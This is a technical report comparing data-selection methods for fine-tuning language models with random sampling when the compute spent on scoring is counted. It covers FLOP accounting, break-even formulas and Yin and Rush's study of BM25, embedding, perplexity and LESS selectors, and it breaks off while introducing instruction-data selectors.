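# Comparing data selection with random sampling when the cost of scoring is counted

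## What scoring costs and what a compute-matched comparison is

Data selection means choosing which examples from a large collection a machine-learning model will train on. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain these models at length on general text, then fine-tune them more briefly on examples of the task or behaviour they want. In their survey of the field, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found substantial redundancy in training corpora, along with material that does not fit the task. If so, training on a small, well-chosen part of a corpus might work as well as training on the whole, with a fraction of the training compute.

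A selector is a method that scores the examples in a set of candidates, called the pool, and keeps some of them. To show that a selector works, researchers usually train one model on the examples it kept and another on the same number of examples drawn at random (the random baseline), then compare the two on a test. This comparison ignores the compute used for scoring, which often involves running a language model over every example in the pool. The same compute could have trained the random baseline on more data, so a selector that beats the baseline at equal dataset size may do worse than the baseline when both use the same total compute.

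### One-shot selection

Most selectors are one-shot methods, which choose their subset once, before training begins. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) describes the procedure for fine-tuning. The developer has a pool of examples and a small validation set that resembles the target task. A utility function estimates how much training on each example in the pool would help on the validation set. The developer ranks the pool by these estimates, takes the highest-ranked examples until the subset is full, and trains on them.

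Data selection aims to find the best subset of examples, but there are too many subsets to try, so methods score examples one by one as a shortcut. According to Yin and Rush, this shortcut assumes that performance rises with more data, with each addition helping no more than the one before, and that the validation and test sets come from the same distribution. Separate scores also ignore overlap, so two near-copies of a useful example both rank high, even though the second adds little.

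A developer who wants the best 5% of examples has to score all of them, because an example is in the top 5% only relative to the rest. Keeping a smaller subset reduces the compute used for training but not for scoring, so scoring takes up a larger share of the total. Aggressive selection can therefore look impressive in a comparison by dataset size but poor in one that counts all the compute.

Online selection, in which the method picks examples repeatedly while the model trains, would let the scores reflect what the model has already learned, but it requires computing scores many times. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the prevalence of one-shot methods to this extra compute.

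### Two ways to set the budget

A data-matched comparison limits the number of examples. Yin and Rush write the selector's problem as choosing the subset S of the pool D that gives the best performance after training, subject to

|S| ≤ K

where K is a number of examples. Scoring does not appear in the constraint, so it is free. A selector could run the largest model in existence over the pool a hundred times and still count as efficient.

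A compute-matched comparison limits the computation. The same problem then has the constraint

cost of training on S + cost of scoring every example in D ≤ K

with K now in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication, and counting FLOPs measures computation independently of the hardware. The sum in the scoring term runs over D, the whole pool, while the training term depends only on S. The random baseline has no scoring term worth mentioning and spends all of K on training.

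Under this constraint, a selector can run out of compute before training starts. Suppose the budget is 20% of the compute needed to train once on the whole pool, and scoring the whole pool would take 33% of that same amount. The random baseline trains on a fifth of the pool, while the selector uses up its budget with more than a third of the pool still unscored.

Some studies that are presented as compute-aware leave out the compute used for scoring. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) defines its budget C as a number of forward and backward passes in training, and looks for the subset that gives the lowest validation loss after exactly C steps. This improves on methods that assume training to convergence, because the best subset for a short run may differ from the best subset for a long one. But the budget covers only the final training run, not the work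 of finding the subset. This makes it closer to a data-matched comparison, except that it matches the number of training steps instead of the number of examples.

A data-matched comparison is still the right test for some questions. If experts must write or check each training example by hand, examples are the scarce resource, and a few hours of scoring on a cluster matter little. The comparison also isolates whether a score carries any information about an example's usefulness, but it cannot support the claim that selection saves compute.

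### Counting FLOPs: the 2N and 6N rules

Two approximations are enough for most of the compute calculations. Running a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a text is called a forward pass, and it takes about 2N FLOPs per token. A training step, which runs the model and then updates it, takes about 6N FLOPs per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out both figures, and Yin and Rush use them to count compute.

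The factors come from matrix multiplication, which accounts for nearly all the computation in these models. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, gives a short derivation for one layer with n weights. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2n FLOPs per token. Training also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, which measure how much the loss (the model's error) would change with each quantity in the network. Computing the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which carries the error back to earlier layers, takes another 2n FLOPs. Computing the gradient with respect to the weights, which is used to update them, takes 2n more. A training step therefore takes 6n FLOPs per token, three times as many as a forward pass.

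Running one token through a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 billion FLOPs, and training on that token takes 42 billion.

The rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, ignores it on the ground that it typically takes under 10% of the compute in the models concerned. By the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the 2N figure by a fraction equal to the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the size of its internal vectors). At a width of 4,096, the increase is 2% for a text of 1,024 tokens, 8% for 4,096 tokens and 67% for 32,768 tokens. Yin and Rush counted all the operations for three Llama 2 models and got totals 12% to 20% above the 6N rule. The correction raises the compute for both scoring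 and training, so most of it cancels in the ratio of scoring compute to training compute.

Two refinements matter more. First, some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N should be the number of active parameters, as in the GPT-3 paper's table. Second, training takes less compute with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide for users of its training library, reports a finding by Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. This is because frozen weights need no weight gradient, which removes one of the three equal parts of the step derived above and leaves about 4N of the original 6N.

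### The price of each kind of score

M is the number of parameters in the scoring model, which runs over the pool to produce the scores. This model may be the one that will later be trained, or a smaller or larger one. The last column of the table is in units of one training step on the same token.

| Score | Work per pool example | FLOPs per pool token | Share of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|
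| Word overlap | counting terms on an ordinary processor | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small embedding model (220 million parameters) | one forward pass | 0.44 billion | 1%, if the trained model has 7 billion parameters |
| Perplexity | one forward pass | 2M | 33%, if M = N |
| Gradient | one forward and one backward pass | 6M | 100%, if M = N |
| LLM judge | one forward pass over instructions, example and verdict | 2M × tokens processed ÷ tokens in the example | often above 33%, if M = N |

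Word-overlap retrieval treats the validation examples as search queries. The standard formula, BM25, scores a candidate by how often it contains the words of a query, and the selector averages these scores over the validation set. Yin and Rush count this as one FLOP per data point. The figure is nominal, but no realistic figure would change the comparison.

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the selector keeps the candidates whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of the validation examples. The compute required depends on which model makes the vectors. Yin and Rush used the 220-million-parameter model in the table. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the vectors from the internal states of the model they plan to train, which requires a full forward pass, so this takes as much compute as scoring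 by perplexity.

A perplexity score measures how well a language model predicts an example. It is calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token, which takes one forward pass. Some selectors keep the examples the model predicts worst, and others keep those with scores in the middle of the range.

A gradient-based influence score estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the validation loss. It is the inner product of two loss gradients, one on the example and one on the validation set. If both gradients point the same way, a step that reduces one loss also reduces the other. The selector computes the validation gradient only once, but every example in the pool needs its own forward and backward pass, which is the same compute as a training step. So gradient scoring with a model of equal size takes as much compute as training on the entire pool, without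 producing a trained model.

That figure is a minimum. LESS, a gradient method, first trains a warm-up model and then takes gradients at several stages of that training. Ivison and colleagues, who tested LESS, count three gradient passes over the pool, or 18M per token. Yin and Rush, who also tested it, put its total compute at about five times that of perplexity scoring.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate each example. It processes the rating instructions and the example, then generates a verdict. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the same two FLOPs per parameter for each token processed, plus attention over the combined length of the input and output. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) counts input tokens and generated tokens separately, because attention takes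 more compute for tokens later in a sequence. Leaving attention aside, each token of either kind takes 2M FLOPs for a model with M parameters.

Suppose an example has 400 tokens, the instructions have 300, and the verdict is a bare number that takes 10. The judge processes 710 tokens at 2M FLOPs each, or 1,420M in total, while training on the example takes 400 × 6N = 2,400N. If the judge and the model being trained are the same size, scoring takes 59% as much compute as training on the example. This rises to 84% if the judge writes a 300-token explanation before the number. Storing the processed instructions and reusing them for every example would save some of this compute. The larger problem is that developers tend to want a judge more capable than the model they are training. Scoring the whole pool with a judge ten times the model's size takes as much compute as 5.9 training passes over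 the pool, even if the judge gives only bare numbers.

### The break-even formula

These prices convert into an amount of random data. Let the pool contain T tokens. The selector keeps a fraction f of them, and training goes over the kept data E times (E epochs). With a perplexity score the total cost is

2M × T + 6N × E × f × T

A random subset that makes up a fraction g of the pool costs

6N × E × g × T

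The comparison is compute-matched when the two are equal. Dividing both by 6N × E × T gives

g = f + M/(3NE)

For a gradient score the scoring term is 6M × T, and the same steps lead to

g = f + M/(NE)

A perplexity selector that keeps a fraction f of the pool has to beat a random subset of size f + M/(3NE), not just one of size f. The added term is the compute used for scoring, expressed as a share of the pool. Pool size cancels out, and so, approximately, does the compute for attention, provided that the kept examples are about as long as the average one. If the selector favors long examples, training takes more compute than the formula counts.

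With f = 5% and one epoch, the random subset that costs the same is:

| Scoring model | Perplexity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as the trained model | 38% | 105% |
| Five times smaller | 12% | 25% |
| Ten times smaller | 8% | 15% |

In the first row, a developer scores the pool with the model that will later train. A data-matched comparison tests the perplexity selector against a random 5% of the pool, while a compute-matched one tests it against a random 38%, nearly eight times as much data. For the gradient selector, the compute-matched baseline can train once on every example and have some budget left over, so selecting data this way takes more compute than training on the whole pool. Yin and Rush reach the same conclusion from their own cost model, in which a gradient selector at equal size can never be the best use of compute.

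Scoring with a smaller model considerably reduces the size of the compute-matched random sample. The matched sample is 12% of the data for a perplexity model one-fifth the size of the trained model, and 15% for a gradient model one-tenth the size. Whether a small model ranks examples well enough for a large one is a separate empirical question.

More epochs also favor selection, because scoring happens once while training repeats. At two epochs, with the scoring model and the trained model the same size, the compute-matched random subset falls to 22% of the pool for perplexity scoring and 55% for gradient scoring. Sharing one set of scores among several training runs also favors selection. LESS makes three gradient passes, which triples the amount added for scoring and raises the same two-epoch baseline to 155% of the pool.

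LoRA also makes it harder for perplexity selectors to beat random sampling. If training takes 4N compute per token and scoring still takes 2M, the added term becomes M/(2NE). When the scoring and trained models are the same size and training lasts one epoch, the matched random subset grows from 38% to 55%. Yin and Rush fine-tuned with LoRA but counted each training step at the full rate, noting only that the added matrices require little compute. If the two-thirds figure applies to their runs, they overstated training compute, which favored perplexity scoring in the comparison.

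Fractions can hide how fast the bill grows with the pool. Ivison and colleagues train for two epochs, and in one set of experiments they select 10,000 examples first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. By the formula, an equal-size perplexity selector costs as much as training on 43,000 random examples in the small pool and on about 980,000 in the large one. The selected dataset has the same size both times. (Their own charge is higher still. They put an extra factor of 2 on the pass over the pool, for perplexity and embeddings, and give no reason for it. In the training term the same factor stands for the two epochs.)

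A developer could reduce the compute used for scoring by scoring only a random part of the pool. For example, the developer could score a random fifth of the pool with an equal-size model and keep the best quarter of that fifth, which is 5% of the pool. Scoring the fifth and training on the selected 5% together take as much compute as training on a random 12% of the pool. Selecting 5% by scoring the whole pool with a model five times smaller would take the same amount. But the best quarter of a random fifth will usually contain weaker examples than the best twentieth of the whole pool.

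The formula gives the amount of random data that would take as much compute as selection, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a model trained on that data. Suppose a model reaches 60% on some test after training on a random 5% of a pool, and 64% after training on a selected 5%. Selection is then four points better at equal dataset size. If a random 38% takes the same total compute as selection and brings the model to 66%, selection is two points worse at equal compute. If the pool is full of material irrelevant to the test, a random 38% might bring the model to only 62%, and selection would be two points better even with scoring counted. The outcome depends on how steeply accuracy rises with additional random data for a given model, pool and task, and only training runs can measure that.

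## Perplexity and gradient scores in fine-tuning: the 2024 study by Yin and Rush

Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models on subsets of one pool to compare data selection methods at equal total compute, counting both scoring and training. Selecting by perplexity or gradient scores gave better examples than methods that need less compute, but for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters the improvement did not justify the extra compute. These scores matched the other methods only when they used a 7-billion-parameter model to choose data for a 70-billion-parameter one.

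### The experiment

The pool combined four public instruction datasets, which pair requests with answers, for a total of about 271,000 examples and 95.7 million tokens. Flan V2 and CoT supplied 100,000 examples each, mostly existing language-processing exercises rewritten as instructions. The CoT examples also include written-out reasoning. Dolly added 15,011 examples and Open Assistant 1 added 55,668, all with answers that people wrote from scratch.

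The study considers a developer who wants a model for one task but has only a general-purpose pool of training data. Three benchmarks served as target tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The selection methods had 285 validation examples to represent the target task for MMLU, 69 for BBH and 50 for IFEval.

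Yin and Rush trained Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the pool, always for one epoch. They also trained the newer Llama 3 8B as a check. They selected the subsets using random sampling, BM25, embedding similarity, perplexity and LESS. For perplexity and LESS, they always scored the data with the small model of the family, so the trained model was the same size as the scoring model, or about two or ten times as large.

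For the perplexity selector, Yin and Rush took the extra step of fine-tuning the scoring model on the validation examples. They then measured how well it predicted each example in the pool. For MMLU they kept examples with scores in the middle of the range, and for BBH they kept those the model predicted worst. A developer with a new task would have to guess which version suits it, or do training runs with both.

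Each result is an average over five random seeds for the two smallest budgets and three for the others. At 128 examples per update, training on 2.5% of the pool takes only 53 updates, compared with about 2,100 for the whole pool. Yin and Rush doubled the learning rate at 2.5% and 5% so that training would converge.

### How BM25 picks examples

BM25 does more than count shared words. The selector first counts how many examples in the pool contain each word, and gives rare words a high weight and common ones a weight near zero. With one validation example as the query, it then scores every example x in the pool:

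score(x) = sum over query words w of: weight(w) × n(w, x) × (k + 1) / (n(w, x) + k × L(x))

Here n(w, x) is the number of times the word w occurs in x. L(x) corrects for length, since longer examples contain more matching words by chance. It equals 1 for an example of average length and is larger for longer ones. The constant k, usually between 1.2 and 2, makes each repeated match add less to the score, so an example with twenty occurrences of a matching word scores only slightly higher than one with ten.

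The selector then averages these scores over the validation set. For a validation question about contract law, examples that contain words like "plaintiff" and "breach" would score higher, whatever their task.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, give an example of BM25 selecting poorly. Their query was one Bengali question-answering example. BM25 ranked Bengali text from an unrelated task, filling in masked words, highest. Their own method, also called LESS, picked an English example in which the model must answer a question from a passage. That example shares no vocabulary with the query but trains the same skill.

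### How LESS picks examples

LESS scores each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the validation gradient. But gradients change as the model learns, and what the model learns depends on which examples the selector picks. Xia and colleagues avoid this circularity with a short trial run on randomly chosen examples.

1. **Warm-up training.** The developer fine-tunes the scoring model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and saves a copy (a checkpoint) after each epoch.
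2. **Gradients for the pool.** For each checkpoint and each example in the pool, the developer computes a gradient for the LoRA weights, which number less than 2% of the model's parameters. The developer converts it into the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would make. A random projection then compresses each update to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.
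3. **Gradients for the target.** The developer does much the same for the validation examples, without the Adam conversion, and averages the gradients within each subtask, such as one MMLU subject.
4. **Similarity.** The score of example z for subtask j adds up the similarity at the four checkpoints:

score(z, j) = sum over checkpoints i of: η(i) × cos(g(i, j), u(i, z))

In this formula, g is the target gradient, u is the update from example z, and η(i) is the average learning rate in epoch i, which gives more weight to epochs with larger training steps. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An example's final score is its highest score on any subtask, so a high score on one subtask is enough for it to be selected.

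The cosine replaces the plain inner product because the inner product would favor short examples. Long answers tend to have smaller gradients, since each gradient is an average over many tokens. Xia and colleagues found that this bias toward short examples made the selected data markedly worse.

LESS was also tested without its compute-heavy parts. With Llama 2 7B and 5% of the pool, random sampling averaged 46.0 points over three benchmarks, and the full LESS method averaged 49.3. Without the warm-up, LESS averaged 46.2, hardly better than random. With a single checkpoint, it averaged 47.8, a little over half of the gain for a quarter of the gradient computation.

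### Scoring costs as shares of a training epoch

Yin and Rush list one figure per selector for the compute used in scoring. The shares in the table are calculated by dividing each figure by the compute for one training epoch on the full pool. Yin and Rush calculate 46.9 billion FLOPs per training token for the 7B model, 88.2 billion for 13B and 503 billion for 70B. The pool has 95.7 million tokens, so an epoch takes 4.5 × 10^18, 8.4 × 10^18 and 4.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, respectively.

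| Selector | Scoring cost in FLOPs | Epochs at 7B | Epochs at 13B | Epochs at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10^8 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10^16 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10^18 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10^18 | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Scoring takes the same number of FLOPs whatever the size of the model being trained, because the scoring model is always the 7B one, so only the training compute increases with size.

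When the selector keeps 5% of the pool, perplexity selection plus training takes as much compute at 7B as training on a random 39% of the pool. This share falls to 23% at 13B and 8% at 70B. LESS plus training takes 189% of the compute needed to train on the whole pool at 7B, 103% at 13B and 22% at 70B.

The perplexity figure leaves out the preliminary fine-tuning on the validation set. An example script in Yin and Rush's released code runs this fine-tuning for 25 epochs. For MMLU, that means processing about 7,100 examples, under 3% of the number in the pool, so the omission makes little difference.

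The LESS figure may be much too low. Yin and Rush estimated the FLOPs for its gradients from running times instead of counting them directly. They calculated that the warm-up takes 0.2 epochs of compute (four passes over 5% of the pool). Xia and colleagues had reported that, on one A100 processor, the warm-up took 6 hours and the gradients took 48, so Yin and Rush put the total at nine times the warm-up, or 1.8 epochs.

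Counted in FLOPs, the gradients alone come to more than that. A gradient pass over the whole pool equals one epoch of training, so four checkpoints make 4 epochs and the total is 4.2. The reported storage confirms that the 48 hours covered four checkpoints. About 271,000 examples × 4 checkpoints × 8,192 numbers at two bytes each come to 17.7 gigabytes, exactly the size that Xia and colleagues give. (Ivison and colleagues count three passes, which would still make LESS more expensive than 1.8 epochs.)

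A developer who pays by the hour may prefer the lower figure, because the gradient passes apparently ran faster per token than the warm-up training. But Yin and Rush compare methods by FLOPs, and by that measure they were generous to LESS.

### Results at equal data and at equal compute

When Yin and Rush counted only training compute, LESS consistently performed best on MMLU at 7B, and perplexity was the next best method. This data-matched comparison confirms that gradient scores help identify which examples are useful.

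Counting the scoring compute reversed the ranking. At 7B, BM25 and embeddings did significantly better than perplexity and LESS for the same total compute, and Llama 3 8B gave nearly identical results on MMLU. BM25 and embeddings chose similar examples, which Yin and Rush give as the reason the two methods had similar accuracy. LESS chose the most distinctive subsets.

At 13B parameters, the selectors that need little compute still led, but perplexity narrowed the gap. With more than 5% of the pool selected, it outperformed embeddings on MMLU, and at 25% it came close to the Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run beats at the same or lower compute. Yin and Rush fit a line through these runs, with accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and compare every method against it.

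At 70B, perplexity and LESS outperformed BM25 and embeddings for the first time, on both MMLU and BBH. They became the best use of compute once the subset exceeded about 5% of the pool. This is plausible because perplexity scoring at 70B adds compute equal to only 3% of a training epoch (see the cost table), so even a small gain in accuracy can justify it.

The results for LESS at the smaller sizes depend heavily on the one-epoch limit. A run without scoring could use at most one epoch of compute, which is enough to train on the whole pool once. The smallest LESS run, on 2.5% of the pool, used about 1.87 epochs of compute at 7B and just over one epoch at 13B. Every LESS run at these sizes therefore used more compute than any BM25 or random run. LESS could reach the frontier only if its selected subset produced a better model than every run that used less compute, including training on the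 entire pool.

Perplexity can be compared with BM25 and random selection at similar levels of compute. The perplexity run that used the least compute took 0.37 epochs at 7B and 0.21 at 13B, well within the range of the BM25 and random runs.

### How random sampling fared

Later papers tend to describe the study as favoring random sampling. Ivison and colleagues cite it as evidence that common selectors underperform random sampling when the compute used for selection is counted. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* claims more broadly that, in empirical studies, no selector consistently beats random sampling across budgets.

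Yin and Rush recommend selectors that need little compute, such as BM25. They plot the random runs beside the others but never rank random sampling against BM25 and embeddings in the text. For their illustrative simulation, they chose parameters that assume, rather than show, that BM25 extracts more from each unit of compute than random sampling does.

Xia and colleagues provide some numbers for this comparison. They used a pool of about the same size from the same four source datasets. Since BM25 costs practically nothing, comparing it with random sampling at equal dataset size also compares them at equal compute. These are their results for Llama 2 7B:

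| Benchmark | Random 5% | BM25 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

BM25 scored about one point higher than random sampling on MMLU and BBH and about the same on TydiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages. The one-point advantage may not be real, because random sampling varied by about half a point between seeds, and a single BBH score, based on only 920 questions, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But these results give no evidence that random sampling is better than BM25, so "selection loses to random" is too broad a summary.

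The summary fits LESS much better. One epoch of training on the whole pool, which is a random sample of 100%, takes about half as much compute as a LESS run at 7B. In the table, training on the whole pool beats LESS on MMLU and BBH, the two benchmarks that the studies share, but LESS scores 2.2 points higher on TydiQA. Yin and Rush did not test TydiQA, and LESS might have reached their frontier if they had.

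The table is only a rough guide to the one-epoch study, because Yin and Rush say that Xia and colleagues worked in a multi-epoch setting. Longer training increases the compute needed to use the whole pool. With four epochs of final training, the whole pool would take 4 epochs of compute, while LESS would take 1.84 for scoring and 0.2 for training. The compute-matched random sample would be about half the pool. Its accuracy would probably fall between that of the random 5% and that of the whole pool. LESS also falls in that range on MMLU and BBH, so the published numbers are not enough to determine which is better.

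### The fitted performance curve

To predict where an expensive selector starts to pay, Yin and Rush fit a curve to their results:

P(k) = P0 + (Pmax − P0) × (1 − exp(−λ × C(k) / C(D)))

P(k) is the accuracy after training on k examples, P0 is the accuracy before fine-tuning, and Pmax is the upper limit on accuracy. C(k) is the compute for scoring the pool and training on k examples, and C(D) is the compute for scoring the pool and training on all of it. λ sets how quickly accuracy approaches Pmax. If λ is 5, using a fifth of C(D) raises accuracy 63% of the way from P0 to Pmax.

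Some selectors use a lot of compute before training starts, but they have a higher λ if they choose better examples. In their simulation, Yin and Rush set λ to 5 for random sampling, 10 for BM25, 40 for perplexity and 80 for gradients. With these values, the methods that need little compute for scoring do best at small compute budgets, and the others overtake them when training takes so much compute that scoring takes little by comparison.

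The formula includes scoring compute in C(k), so it wrongly predicts that accuracy rises as soon as scoring begins, even if the model never trains. For LESS at 7B with λ at 80, it predicts an accuracy almost at the ceiling before the first training step. In the actual fits, P0 can vary between methods and absorb some of this error, but then it no longer represents the untrained model's accuracy.

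Yin and Rush also assume that all methods reach the same ceiling after one epoch. This must be true at 100% of the pool, where every selector keeps everything. But their curve can only rise as k grows, so it cannot describe a pool in which the best 5% is better than the whole. Xia and colleagues found that a selected 5% beat the full pool on TydiQA with Llama 2 7B. With Mistral 7B, it did so on all three benchmarks, scoring 61.8 against 60.4 on MMLU, 60.3 against 57.7 on TydiQA and 56.0 against 53.0 on BBH. They suspect that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a given target. For such pools, the curve underestimates what selection can achieve.

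Yin and Rush take the close fit of their curves as support for the general pattern that further gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. But each curve has two or three adjustable parameters and is fitted to results at only six budgets, so a close fit is not hard to get. Readers cannot check the parameters because the appendix has the words "fitted value" where the numbers should be. According to the notes to the code, the parameters are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, since the rate of improvement depends on the model and the dataset.

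### The 5x and 10x model size ratios

Yin and Rush used the curves to derive a rule for how much larger the trained model should be than the scoring model. They recalculated the curves from the 7B and 13B runs for larger trained models, where scoring takes a smaller share of the total compute, and found the size at which each curve crosses the frontier. The trained model had to be about 5 times the size of the scoring model for perplexity, or 35B, and about 10 times for gradients, or 70B. The results were consistent across MMLU and BBH.

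In the 70B runs, the trained model was ten times the size of the scoring model and LESS outperformed the selectors that need less compute, which supports the ratio for gradients. The runs also show that a 7B model can rank examples usefully for a 70B one, which a calculation of compute alone could not establish.

The evidence for perplexity is weaker because Yin and Rush trained no 35B model. Perplexity fell just short of the frontier at a ratio of 1.9 and was competitive at 10, so its break-even point could be anywhere between those ratios. The same is true of LESS. The more precise figures, and the claim that gradients require twice the ratio that perplexity does, depend on the curve rather than on the runs alone.

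The ratio for gradients also depends on the low estimate of LESS's compute. If LESS takes 4.2 epochs of compute at 7B instead of 1.84, the trained model has to be about 23 times the size of the scoring model before scoring takes up the same share of an epoch. At 70B, scoring would take 0.39 epochs instead of 0.17. LESS might still be worthwhile there, but the published comparison does not show that it is.

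Yin and Rush raised the ratio by training larger models. For most developers, the practical way is to use a smaller scoring model, say 0.7B for a 7B model. The formula gives the same result either way, but a very small model may rank examples less well. However, Xia and colleagues found that even the 14-million-parameter Pythia model chose useful data for much larger Pythia models, although it could not do the target tasks itself. Neither study tested a Llama scoring model smaller than 7B.

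### Sharing the gradients among several tasks

LESS suits a developer who wants several specialized models from one pool, because the warm-up and the pool gradients do not depend on the target. For each new task, the developer computes gradients for a few dozen or a few hundred validation examples and compares them with the stored pool gradients, which takes under a minute. The perplexity selector requires another pass over the pool for every new task, because Yin and Rush fine-tune its scoring model on each target's validation set.

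Yin and Rush divided the compute LESS uses for scoring by the number of tasks and looked for the point at which LESS reaches the frontier. The last column gives the calculated scoring compute per task at that point.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Tasks to reach the frontier | Tasks to pass it | Scoring cost per task on passing, in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MMLU | 10 | 20 | 0.09 |
| 13B | MMLU | 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
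| 7B | BBH | 10 | none given | – |
| 13B | BBH | 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 7B | IFEval | 5 | 10 | 0.18 |
| 13B | IFEval | 2 | 5 | 0.20 |

Depending on the model and benchmark, LESS passes the frontier at between 5 and 20 tasks. The scoring compute per task at that point varies less than the task count. It is about a tenth of an epoch of training on MMLU and BBH, and about a fifth on IFEval. This suggests a rule of thumb that, in this setting, LESS should use no more than 10% to 20% of an epoch's compute on scoring per trained model. A developer can reach that level with more tasks, a larger trained model or a smaller scoring model.

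The thresholds are approximate, since Yin and Rush checked only a few task counts, such as 1, 5, 10 and 20. They are also calculations, because the study had only three target tasks. A result for 20 tasks assumes 19 others on which LESS helps as much as it does on MMLU. If LESS really takes 4.2 epochs of compute, the threshold for MMLU at 7B rises from 20 tasks to about 46.

Developers can also reuse the scores for other models. Xia and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on data that Llama 2 7B had selected, and it scored higher than with random data by 0.6 points on MMLU, 4.8 on TydiQA and 1.5 on BBH. *ICONS* (2025), which presents a gradient selector for models that process both images and text, argues that future developers could reuse the stored gradients too. They would still have to compute gradients for any examples added later, and for every example if they switched to a new pool.

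In their survey, Schmidt and colleagues similarly conclude from the study that a compute-intensive selector is justified only when the compute it uses is spread over enough downstream training. One epoch of fine-tuning a single 7B model is far too little.

### Limits of the study and later work

Yin and Rush list three limitations of their study. They trained for only one epoch, kept most hyperparameters fixed, and left out some kinds of selector, such as those that use a trained classifier.

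The one-epoch limit matters most for their conclusion. Fine-tuning often runs for several epochs, and at four, LESS at 7B would take 46% as much compute as training on the whole pool, down from 184% at one epoch. More epochs would also have allowed a comparison between LESS and other methods at the same level of compute. But later epochs repeat examples the model has already seen, so they may add less accuracy than the first, for both selected and random data.

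Using the same hyperparameters throughout could favor any of the methods. A learning rate that suits training on the full pool may be wrong for a few dozen updates on 2.5% of it, and the best rate for unusual, high-perplexity examples may differ from the best rate for a random sample. Tuning each method separately would be fairer, but the tuning runs would also use compute.

The selectors also rank the pool once and use the same ranking at every budget. Schmidt and colleagues report evidence that easier examples help more in short training runs, and harder or more varied ones in long runs. A selector that adjusted its ranking to the budget might do better at 2.5% or at 50% than the ones in the study.

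Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so the models are now several generations old. The results for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B agree, which is somewhat reassuring because Llama 3 was pretrained on almost eight times as much data (15.6 trillion tokens against 2 trillion). But Yin and Rush tested Llama 3 only at the small size, where the selectors that need little compute do best. The case for selectors that need more compute depends on the 70B result, which comes from Llama 2 alone.

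The pool was also small compared with those used for deployed models, which often train on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. Ivison and colleagues criticized the study for its small pool and for training for only one epoch. They used pools of millions of examples, trained for two epochs, and found that an embedding-based selector beat random sampling even when its scoring compute was included.

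## Judge scores, difficulty scores and embeddings for instruction data

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a pretrained language model to follow requests, using examples that pair a request with a good answer. Two studies of selectors for this data counted the cost of scoring and reached opposite conclusions. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that scoring often cost more than training on the whole pool and did not reliably beat random sampling. Ivison and colleagues found a selector that beat random sampling by about two points with less total compute. Much of the difference comes from the kind of selector. Diddee and Ippolito tested selectors that pick examples judged good in general, while the successful selector in the other study used sample questions from the tests.

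### How Alpagasus, Cherry and DEITA work

Alpagasus uses an LLM judge to score every example in the pool from 1 to 5, then trains on the examples with the highest scores. The judge is GPT-3.5, which OpenAI charges outside users for by the token.

Cherry looks for difficult examples. The developer runs the base model over the pool, groups the requests into 100 clusters by the model's internal vectors, and takes ten from each cluster. A short fine-tuning run on these 1,000 examples produces the scoring model. For each request Q and answer A, the developer then computes an instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

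IFD(Q, A) = loss on A when the model sees Q first / loss on A alone

Suppose the loss on an answer is 2.0 when the model sees no request. The score is 0.5 if the request lowers the loss to 1.0, and 0.9 if the request lowers it only to 1.8. Cherry ranks the example higher in the second case. A high score can mean that the model has something to learn from the example, but an answer that doesn't fit its request would also get a high score.

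DEITA replaces the paid judge with a smaller model trained to imitate ChatGPT's ratings of complexity and quality. A diversity filter then goes through the examples from highest score to lowest and skips any that are too similar to one already kept, because scoring each example separately doesn't exclude near-copies.

### How the three selectors did against random sampling

Diddee and Ippolito ran these selectors on four pools: Dolly (15,000 examples), Alpaca (52,000), FLAN (88,000) and Evol (196,000). They added a fourth selector that keeps the examples with the longest answers. They selected up to 10,000 examples from each pool, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, for three epochs.

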